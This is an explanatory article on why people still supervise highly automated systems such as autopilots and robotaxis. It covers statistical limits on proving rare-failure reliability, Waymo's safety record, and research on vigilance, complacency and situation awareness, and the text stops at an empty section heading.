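# Why humans still supervise automated systems that rarely fail but can fail catastrophically

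## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

Many automated systems run almost entirely by themselves but still have a person present in case something goes wrong. An airliner flies most of a trip on autopilot, with two pilots in the cockpit. According to PBS's *Government not ensuring airline pilots' skills are sharp*, pilots closely monitor the automated systems and typically fly by hand only briefly, during take-off and landing. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reports that automation has contributed significantly to safety. It also reports that automation has changed the job so much that airline pilots now spend most of their time monitoring flight deck systems.

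A robotaxi drives itself with nobody in the driver's seat, and the people who support it work in a remote centre. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, reports in *Advice, not control* (2026) that it had about 70 of these agents on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly one agent for every 43 vehicles, whereas an airliner has two pilots. Waymo's agents do not drive the cars or watch them continuously.

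People describe both arrangements as keeping a human in the loop. The phrase covers several different jobs, and whether the human makes the system safer depends a good deal on which job they are doing.

### In the loop and on the loop

In a control loop, a system senses its surroundings, chooses an action, carries it out and senses again. A *human in the loop* is a person whose action or approval the system needs before it proceeds. A *human on the loop* watches a system that acts by itself, and can step in. People blur the two in everyday usage, partly because "human in the loop" has more than one origin. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where people's interactions with a system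 are used to train it.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify a person's role by what happens if that person does nothing. If the system then produces no decision, the person is a "gate" and is in the loop. If the system carries on, the person is a "switch" and is on the loop. A manager who must sign off every decision is therefore in the loop even when the signature has become a formality. One person can also have several roles in the same system. Baum and Laux imagine a car that needs its driver to confirm every lane change (in the loop), picks its own route unless the driver overrides it (on the loop), and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to correct it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) calls a system that works without direct human input or intervention *human out of the loop*.

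By this test, an airline pilot with the autopilot engaged is on the loop, even if people call it something else. A remote agent is in the loop only for questions that must be answered before the car can continue. The word *supervisor* covers anyone whose job is to watch, advise or take over from an automated system, whether on board or from a distance.

A *takeover* is the transfer of control from the automation to a person. It may be planned, as when a pilot disconnects the autopilot before landing, or it may come without warning. A *fallback* is the person, simpler program or stopping manoeuvre that replaces the main system when it cannot continue. The fallback has to bring the system to a *safe state*, a condition in which it can remain without danger. A lift stopped level with a floor is in a safe state.

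An aircraft at cruising altitude has no safe state within easy reach. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that a process should shut down automatically if doing so is simple and cheap. A process like an aircraft in flight must be stabilised instead, so someone or something has to keep controlling it. She ruled out people as the fallback for failures that run their course within a few seconds. A plant with such failures needs a reliable automatic response, she argued, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

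### Who must act when the system fails?

For road vehicles, ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) defines six levels of driving automation, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). The levels are more useful as descriptions of what the human and the system each do than as grades of technical quality. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for supervision, and a single question separates them.

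| Level | Who watches the road? | Who must act when the system fails? |
|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | The driver | The driver, with or without a warning |
| 3, conditional automation | The system | A person in the vehicle, when the system requests it or the vehicle breaks down |
| 4, high automation | The system | The system |

At Level 2 the car steers and controls its own speed, but the person behind the wheel is still the driver. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, summarizes the rule as "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving."

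At Level 3 the system does all the driving within set limits, for instance in heavy traffic on a motorway. The person becomes a "fallback-ready user", who may stop watching the road but must respond in good time to a request to intervene. According to the role table reproduced in *Level of Driving Automation*, this person also decides whether and how to bring the vehicle to a *minimal risk condition*, the stopped or parked state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot finish its trip.

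At Level 4 the system has to reach that condition by itself. A robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat needs this ability because no one aboard can take over. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The terminology is still changing. A proposed amendment to the UN texts, which appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

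In *Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*, Tellis summarises how a consortium of six carmakers analysed one incident at all three levels. A car is driving itself through a traffic jam on a straight road when debris falls from a truck. The system's designers did not intend it to handle debris. At Level 2 the automation need not recognise the problem, so the driver has to see it. At Level 3 the system must detect that it is approaching its limits and give the driver, who may have been looking elsewhere, enough warning to resume control. At Level 4 the system must find a safe place to stop, and it must keep control while a handover to the driver would be unsafe.

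Level 3 therefore depends on the machine detecting in time that it is nearing the limits of what it can handle, and on the person resuming a task they had left. Tellis acknowledged that the means of bringing the driver back still "requires invention". If the driver does not take over, the standard allows the vehicle to take a last measure such as stopping in its lane.

The levels describe the role that the design assigns to each party, including who should act in a failure, but a person may not perform that role. Under ISO/SAE International's definitions, a driver who neglects the road while adaptive cruise control is running still has the role of driver.

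Scales of this kind go back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles. In the later version that Baum and Laux discuss, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. These levels are unrelated to the driving levels. The step from 5 to 6 moves the person from in the loop to on the loop. If the supervisor isn't paying attention, the process stops at level 5, but at level 6 it continues and every mistake goes through.

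### Four jobs for one human

The levels of driving automation mainly describe who controls the vehicle. In automated systems generally, the human in the loop may have any of four jobs: watching for faults, taking control, responding to the system's requests for input, or carrying responsibility.

The same person often has to monitor an automated system and take control from it, but the two tasks have different requirements. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish error detection from handover. Error detection depends on whether the error is detectable, whether the supervisor can spot it, and whether the available interventions work. Handover requires enough awareness of the situation to take control safely. A driver using Level 2 automation has to do both, while a Level 3 user mostly needs to be ready to take over and can let the system watch for hazards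 on the road.

A newer job for the human in the loop is answering the automated system's questions. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists the terms "remote assistance" and "remote driving" among the more important changes in that year's revision of the standard. A remote driver operates the vehicle from a distance. In remote assistance, as Waymo describes its own, the car requests help and a human agent replies with advice that the driving software may use or reject. The agent may never learn of a fault that the software has not recognised, because the car will not send a request.

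Carrying responsibility means answering for the outcome to an employer, a regulator or a court. A person can do this without seeing the road or having access to the controls, so an organisation can give the responsibility to someone who could not have prevented the accident. Gaube and colleagues identify the most critical danger of badly designed oversight as giving people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm, which creates an illusion of human control. Baum and Laux argue that putting a person on the loop does not satisfy a legal requirement for human oversight unless that person has the ability, information and authority to intervene.

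The assurance that a system "has a human in the loop" means little unless we know what the human's job is. An airline captain watches, takes control and carries responsibility, while a remote agent may only answer questions.

### Why a rare failure is not a negligible one

Most of the time, supervisors attend to systems that are working properly. The usual justification for paying them is a matter of *expected loss*, the probability of a failure multiplied by the loss it causes:

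expected loss per trip = probability of the failure on one trip × loss if it happens

Suppose a robotaxi service has two kinds of failure (the figures here are invented). Once in 1,000 trips, a car stalls and needs a $200 tow. Once in 10 million trips, a car causes a crash that kills several people and costs $50 million.

- Stalled car: 1/1,000 × $200 = $0.20 per trip
- Fatal crash: 1/10,000,000 × $50,000,000 = $5.00 per trip

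The crash is 10,000 times rarer than the stall but contributes 25 times as much to the expected loss. Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026. At 400,000 a week, a fleet would complete 10 million trips in 25 weeks, so a failure that occurs once per 10 million trips would happen about twice a year.

The same calculation gives a rough value for the supervisor. Someone who prevented half of these crashes would save $2.50 a trip, and could be worth nearly that much in wages despite having nothing to do on almost every trip. But people also cause accidents by intervening when they should have left the machine alone. If mistaken interventions caused one such crash in every 20 million trips, they would cancel the whole saving. The case for a supervisor therefore depends on how often people prevent accidents the system would have had and how often they cause ones it would have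 avoided. Both rates are hard to measure because failures are rare.

The multiplication also rests on the judgement that one loss of $50 million is exactly as bad as 250,000 losses of $200. Many people would reject that judgement when the large loss consists of deaths.

### Bainbridge's paradox

The supervisor's hardest task is handling failures the designers did not plan for. Bainbridge observed that a designer who sees the operator as unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". Those tasks include handling every failure that nobody foresaw. The operator must also check the work of a machine that was given the job because it performs better than the operator. So as automation becomes more advanced, more may depend on the operator, even though the machine has taken over the operator's ordinary work.

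Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck, but her argument has since been applied well beyond both. In *Ironies of Automation*, a tribute that borrows her title, Strauch found that some 1,800 scholarly works had cited Bainbridge's paper by November 2016. Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, judged that the problems Bainbridge raised were still unresolved. Mitchell and colleagues now apply the paradox to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. These citations do not show that the paradox applies equally everywhere. It should matter most where a system has no easy safe state and a person is the only fallback, and least where a machine can simply stop.

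Bainbridge also predicted that people would always have a substantial part in automated systems, because some tasks would not be worth the cost of automating and the public would not accept high-risk systems "with no human component". Passengers now ride in robotaxis with nobody at the wheel, which she might not have expected, but the companies still keep people in the remote centre.

Training cannot fully prepare operators, because no instructor can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge recommended teaching operators general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses. She added that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

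## Why can a good safety record not rule out a rare catastrophe?

Calculating the expected loss requires a probability of failure. The obvious way to estimate it is to run the system and count its failures. A record with no failures still sets an upper limit on the failure rate, but halving that limit requires twice as much operation without a failure. For systems with the strictest safety standards, nobody can run a test long enough to bring the limit down to the required level.

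### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and that what happens in one hour does not affect the next. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians conventionally look for the rate at which so clean a record would occur only 5% of the time:

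e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n failure-free hours is about 3/n. A machine that has run for 3,000 hours without failing could still fail every 1,000 hours on average. It could also be far more reliable, but we can't tell from the record alone.

Civil aviation has a target of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation, which *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes as probably the most frequently quoted requirement of its kind. By the rule of three, showing from experience alone that a system meets this target would take 3 billion failure-free hours. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 100 years to accumulate them. Any design change during that time would cast doubt on the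 evidence from earlier hours.

The target is less extreme than it may look, because it applies to only one of the many critical systems on an aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini note that a system that just meets it would still have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

### Why more testing does not close the gap

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a requirement ten times stricter per hour than the airliner target. Engineers testing a single copy would wait 1.1 million years, on average, for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years. Butler and Finelli added that such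 systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

Engineers usually fix each fault as it appears during testing, and they can use the lengthening gaps between failures to predict how reliable the program has become. But the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it improves reliability less. In tests of a command and control system reported by Littlewood and Strigini, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from one experimental program and found that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

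Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone should believe about the future after a perfect test. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief and revises it in the light of evidence. For an observer who starts with no view about the failure rate, the probability that a system survives another t hours after n clean ones is:

n / (n + t)

A record of n hours without failure gives only an even chance of another n. A thousand hours without failure justify 99% confidence in the next ten hours, 50% in the next thousand, and about 0.1% in the next million.

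An observer who already believes strongly in the system can reach a more favourable answer, but most of the confidence comes from that prior belief. For example, if engineers are willing to test for 1,000 hours and want a median time to failure of a million hours, they essentially have to believe in the million hours before they begin. That belief may well be justified, but the justification has to come from something other than the test.

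### What certifiers rely on instead

Redundancy is the most familiar alternative. If three computers vote on every action, one faulty computer does no harm. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that each give a wrong answer once in a million executions. If the programs fail independently, at least two will be wrong together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution per second, the system would fail roughly once per 100 million hours. Testers can calculate this figure by multiplying failure rates they can measure, without testing for 100 million hours.

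Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli considered that a reasonable assumption for physical breakdowns in hardware that is housed and powered separately. It is less reasonable for design errors. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous errors than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that this happens because some inputs are hard, so an input that one team's program gets wrong is more likely than average to make another team's program fail too. The result is a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault or event disables many units, or a system and its backup, together.

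Testing may not reveal the dependence either. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could test for 100 years and probably not see a joint failure. They might then assume that the versions fail independently and overstate the system's reliability several hundredfold.

The same caution applies to a human backup. A pilot has the advantage of not sharing the software's bugs, but a situation that is hard for the software may be hard for the pilot too.

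Certifiers also rely on process evidence, which shows that developers followed methods with a good reputation. The small number of past projects limits this evidence. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, an observer with no prior view should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the next product falls short. Even this estimate assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no good way to measure similarity between software projects.

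The remaining method is to analyse how the system could fail. In a *failure mode and effects analysis*, engineers go through the components, ask how each could fail and trace what would follow. This is good at finding weak points, but it can't assign a probability to a failure nobody has thought of. Similarly, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification applies only to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be inaccurate.

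DO-178B, the standard for airborne software at the time, set no numerical limit on the probability of software errors because its drafters did not trust any available method of estimating one. Almost two decades later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled their earlier summary of this position, which was that regulators required a very low failure probability but, unable to verify it, adopted "some other, insufficient method of certification". They acknowledged that some people had called this a caricature, but judged that their basic message was still valid, although cheaper computing had made much longer simulated tests possible. They argued that when tests are very long, the main doubt becomes whether the simulation and the checking of its results can be trusted.

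Some practitioners whom Littlewood and Strigini respect do not share their conclusion. They think numerical targets for design faults waste effort and encourage self-delusion. Some complex products do turn out to be extremely reliable, and large fleets eventually build up enough operating history to show it, but that evidence arrives after the decision to deploy.

One way around this problem is to design systems that don't need such reliable software. Draft guidance for the British nuclear industry, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who accept such a limit have to add a separate safeguard in case the software fails.

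### How many miles would prove a car safe?

Road vehicles face a much easier comparison, because human drivers crash far more often than airliners do. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) estimates 36,640 deaths in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is one death in about 3 million hours of driving. *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, projects a lower rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026.

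In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. The human rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. Measuring the cars' fatality rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

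The required mileages still apply, but the estimates of how long it would take to drive them are out of date. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. Its total in December 2025 was 170 million, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). The fleet therefore added about 100 million miles in six months, and at that pace it would need a little over 40 years to reach 8.8 billion.

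At the 2025 fatality rate, the rule of three asks for about 272 million miles without a death. Waymo has covered almost exactly that distance, but its cars have been in fatal crashes. There seems to be no official total, and press reports describe at least three:

- In January 2025 a human-driven SUV ran into stationary traffic in San Francisco at high speed and killed one person. An empty Waymo was waiting at the red light. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* calls this the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless vehicle.
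- In September 2025, according to Understanding AI, a motorcyclist rear-ended a Waymo as it pulled off the road to enter a parking lot. The impact flung the rider in front of another car, and the rider died in hospital.
- In August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police statements in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

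In each account another vehicle struck first. Statistical comparisons usually include such crashes anyway, because the figures for human drivers also include drivers who were not at fault.

Two of the three fatal crashes fall within the 271.3 million miles, which implies a rate of 0.7 per 100 million miles, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 2.7. The true rate could therefore be a tenth of the national figure of 1.10 or more than twice it. Waymo would need to reach about 570 million miles without another fatal crash to bring the upper bound below the national figure.

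Even this comparison is rough. The national rate divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles, so one death in a two-car crash is counted once against both cars' miles. The Waymo tally counts every fatal crash involving one of its cars, which makes the company look worse. The national figure also covers rural roads and freeways, while Waymo's safety figures come from surface streets in five metropolitan areas. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report deaths separately.

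### What the injury figures show

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the evidence about them is much stronger. Waymo compares its crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The approximate counts below are calculated from the reductions it publishes.

| Crash outcome, to June 2026 | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
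|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,020 | 180 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 440 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Chance does not plausibly explain differences this large. There were only three of the most serious crashes, so the margin of error is wide, but the data still suggest a reduction of at least 85% if the benchmark is right.

The 95% reduction in the bottom row covers serious injuries and deaths together, so it doesn't show that deaths fell by 95%. By Waymo's definition, the category should include both of the fatal crashes that happened before July 2026. If it does, two of the three crashes were fatal. That is far too few crashes to estimate what proportion are fatal, but it shows why nobody can infer the death rate from the injury rate. As indirect evidence, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona,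 and simulated its software in their place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers cause, but it has little bearing on mistakes that only a machine would make.

The human benchmark is more disputable than Waymo's own count. Many people never report minor crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. The airbag comparison uses no such correction and still shows an 82% reduction, which suggests that the result does not depend on the adjustment.

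Independent research also supports Waymo's safety record. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The results varied considerably by city. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and the rate in Austin was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample there was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting may explain the San Francisco figure. IIHS also warned that federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers it, so no one can calculate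 its competitors' crash rates.

Some critics accept Waymo's numbers but object to the comparison with average human driving, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo says that it would like to compare itself with sober, attentive drivers, but no one records how many miles they drive. It cites an insurance study that found 90% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles, even with newer cars as the benchmark. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, considers human drivers a reasonable starting point, but *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026) quotes him as saying that robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" to expand.

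The method also leaves out some harm that a stopped car can cause. Waymo includes only crashes in which something touches its vehicle, to match police data on human drivers. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge, according to Understanding AI. The Waymo stopped in a traffic lane, and an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Nothing touched the Waymo, so the crash would not count in the comparison.

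Finally, the safety record measures the whole service, including the remote staff who answer queries from the cars, so it does not show how safe the cars would be without that help.

### Three limits on any record

The rule of three assumes that the system on the road today is the same one that produced the record. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, and Reimer argues that this makes the older miles hard to interpret. Waymo replies that pooling is normal in vehicle safety research, that recent miles dominate the total, and that it assesses each release separately before deployment. Recent miles do dominate the total, but there are too few of them to rule out a death rate above the national one. Even without a death, the 100 million miles from the first half of 2026 would give an upper bound of about 3 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the national rate.

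Most updates presumably make the cars safer. But Littlewood and Strigini were concerned that there is no limit to the damage a bad fix can do, and that only a long run without failure can show that a particular fix was good. They also cited evidence that some large programs reach a stage where another fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

A safety record may not hold when conditions change, because a failure rate describes a system in a particular environment. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that engineers could not calculate a program's reliability in one setting from its reliability in another. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in cities without appreciable snow, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see the restriction to pre-mapped urban roads as a limit on the data. Freeways fall outside the comparison, and California barred Waymo's driverless cars from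 them in November 2026, a few months after the period covered by the figures above.

**Many cars can fail together.** Adding up a fleet's miles treats each car as a separate trial. That is reasonable for a misjudged left turn, but not for a faulty update, network failure or cyberattack that reaches every car at once. For these events, the useful measure of experience is closer to calendar time than to mileage. If an operator has run its fleet for six years without a fleet-wide failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of one every two years, regardless of the fleet's size. In one such failure, in April 2026, robotaxis of the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped across Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

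A larger fleet provides evidence about ordinary crashes faster, but almost none about the likelihood of a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes many vehicles fail at once. It also increases the harm such a failure would do.

### The cost of waiting for proof

Society should not necessarily keep a machine off the road until its makers have proved it safe, because if it is already safer than people, more people die with every year of waiting. Suppose automated cars in general use could prevent a tenth of American road deaths. At the 2025 figure, delaying general use by a year would lead to about 3,700 more deaths. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers early prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Waiting also makes safety harder to prove, because most of the missing evidence on ordinary road deaths can only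 come from driving on public roads.

The argument is strongest where people fail often. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable machine could reduce the risk because human surgeons fail fairly often. The argument is much weaker for airliners, which already have a very low accident rate with two pilots on board, so a new system could be excellent by most standards and still increase the risk.

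The argument also assumes that the machine is safer, which is part of the dispute. The evidence justifies that assumption for injuries on the streets where Waymo operates. It is suggestive for deaths, and there is hardly any evidence about a rare failure across a whole fleet. A sensible response is to expand gradually, so that the number of people exposed grows along with the safety record. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar suggestion in 2011, that some systems could enter service under less stringent requirements. They added that this would be a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and that engineers should not stretch the technical evidence to make it look like anything else.

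## How well do people notice and correct a rare failure?

A human supervisor adds safety only by catching failures the machine misses. To do that, the supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and act in time, so a weakness at any step limits how many failures they correct. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, the supervisor would correct only about two-thirds of these failures (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

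### Watching for something that hardly ever happens

During the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for German submarines. They had extensive training and good reason to concentrate, but they missed more signals as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Mackworth to study the problem. In his clock test (1948), people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies.

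Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. In many later experiments it was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. But some tasks show little or no decline. Adams and colleagues found that people watching 6 to 36 signal sources barely changed in performance over several hours, but missed many signals throughout. A supervisor who stays equally alert for a whole shift may therefore still miss a good deal. Fisk and Schneider found no decrement in tasks that people had practised over several hundred trials, until they could do them with little effort.

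Rare signals are also harder to catch than common ones, even for someone who is not tired. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for tools among semi-transparent everyday objects in an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, people missed four times as large a proportion of the targets, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a similar result from a screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

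This *rare-target effect* also occurs with road hazards. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) showed licensed drivers a third of a second of dashboard video and asked whether it contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road or a car braking suddenly. Sixteen people completed the first experiment, each under both conditions.

| Clips containing a hazard | Hazards missed | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
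|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.2% | 8.6% | 2.31 | 0.24 |
| 4% | 39.7% | 1.4% | 2.53 | 0.99 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell a hazard from a harmless scene (sensitivity) from how much evidence they want before they report one (the criterion):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. When hazards became rare, sensitivity did not change significantly but the criterion rose sharply, so people could still see the hazards about as well but had become less willing to report them.

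Some of that reluctance is sensible. Interrupting a system that is working properly has a cost, so a supervisor who wants to keep losses low should intervene only when:

probability of a real failure × cost of missing it > probability of a false alarm × cost of a needless intervention

If one in 1,000 suspicious events is a real failure, intervening is worthwhile only when a miss does more than 999 times as much harm as a needless intervention. A fatal crash usually meets that condition. The worst outcome for the people watching the videos was seeing the word "incorrect" on a screen, so real drivers may well intervene more readily than they did.

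When Kosovicheva and colleagues stopped telling people after each clip whether they had been right, the difference between rare and common hazards almost disappeared, with people missing 26.6% of rare hazards and 23.6% of common ones. They suggest that drivers give themselves this feedback, because each time they brake for nothing they learn that they didn't need to brake. Someone who checks a reliable machine and finds it right every time may similarly learn that the checks weren't needed.

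### Complacency

Automation complacency means checking a system less because it has been reliable. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people spent four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulator. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while a computer monitored the gauges and corrected faults, and they had to catch any fault it missed. The computer's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for the others. After about 20 minutes, the people whose computer had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at detecting its failures.

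*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report from the same research programme, describes a version with 24 participants in more detail. The computer caught 14 of every 16 faults at its high setting and nine at its low setting. People who experienced both settings were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while the detection rate of those who experienced only one setting stayed low. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the group with only one setting improved but never caught up with the other group.

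This experiment shows the effect of predictable automation more than of excellent automation, because it made no significant difference whether the constant reliability was high or low. Even the high setting left the participant two faults to catch every ten minutes, which is far from rare. Parasuraman and colleagues thought that complacency could still limit performance at 99% or 100% reliability, but they did not test that.

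Complacency also depended on having something else to do. When monitoring the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. A driver using Level 2 automation in principle has only to watch, but drivers find other things to do. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies that compared Level 2 with manual driving, 19 of them on real roads, with 1,482 participants in all. With the automation on, drivers were more likely to look away from the road and to take up other activities, a category that included texting and adjusting the radio.

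Drivers' mental workload did not differ significantly between the two kinds of driving. That is a little surprising, because a common explanation for distraction is that supervising leaves people with too little to do. Workload fell in some of the individual studies and rose in one, whose researchers attributed the increase to the strain of supervising the system for a long time. Vasta and Biondi included research published up to May 2024, so their results predate the newest hands-free systems. The studies measured attention, not crashes. Most glances away do no harm, although the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, had been looking at a phone.

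### Understanding what has gone wrong

After noticing a failure, the supervisor has to work out what the machine was doing and what state it has left things in. Researchers call this knowledge *situation awareness*. People who have only been watching tend to have less of it, so they struggle when they must suddenly run the system themselves, which is known as the *out-of-the-loop problem*. In a classic test, an expert system failed after handling a navigation task. People with poor situation awareness then took longer to make decisions, and how much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept before the failure. Wickens and Kessel had already found that people detect failures better when they control a system by hand than when they monitor an automated one.

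Researchers have since compared different degrees of automation in 18 experiments, which allows a rough test of whether more automation makes the problem worse. The results suggest that more automation tends to improve performance while it works but worsen it when it fails. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average rank correlation between the degree of automation and performance was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand. The correlation with situation awareness, or people's grasp of what is happening, was −0.29.

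The trade-off seems sharpest when the machine begins to choose what to do. When a system identifies a faulty pump but leaves the remedy to the operator, making that choice probably helps the operator keep track of the plant. If the system also selects the remedy, the operator can stop following events. In six experiments comparing designs on either side of this boundary, the correlation with normal performance rose to +0.68 and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The second figure rests on very little evidence because some of the six never tested a breakdown.

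People may also recover better from a failure if they have been carrying out the actions themselves. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) tested 30 people on a simulated control task at various levels of automation. Automating the execution of actions helped most in normal operation, but people who had relied on it recovered less well when the automation failed.

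These correlations show the direction of an effect but not its size, and several of the experiments found no loss at all after a failure. Students were the participants in all but four of the 18 experiments. The three experiments with experts showed no clear difference from the rest, but three is too few to draw a conclusion. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex workplaces, doubt that experiments can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because complex technologies are fundamentally different from simple ones and behave unpredictably. If they are right, the laboratory trade-off is a reason to look for the same problem in a control room or cockpit, but designers cannot use it to estimate how large the problem will be there.

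### Taking control in time

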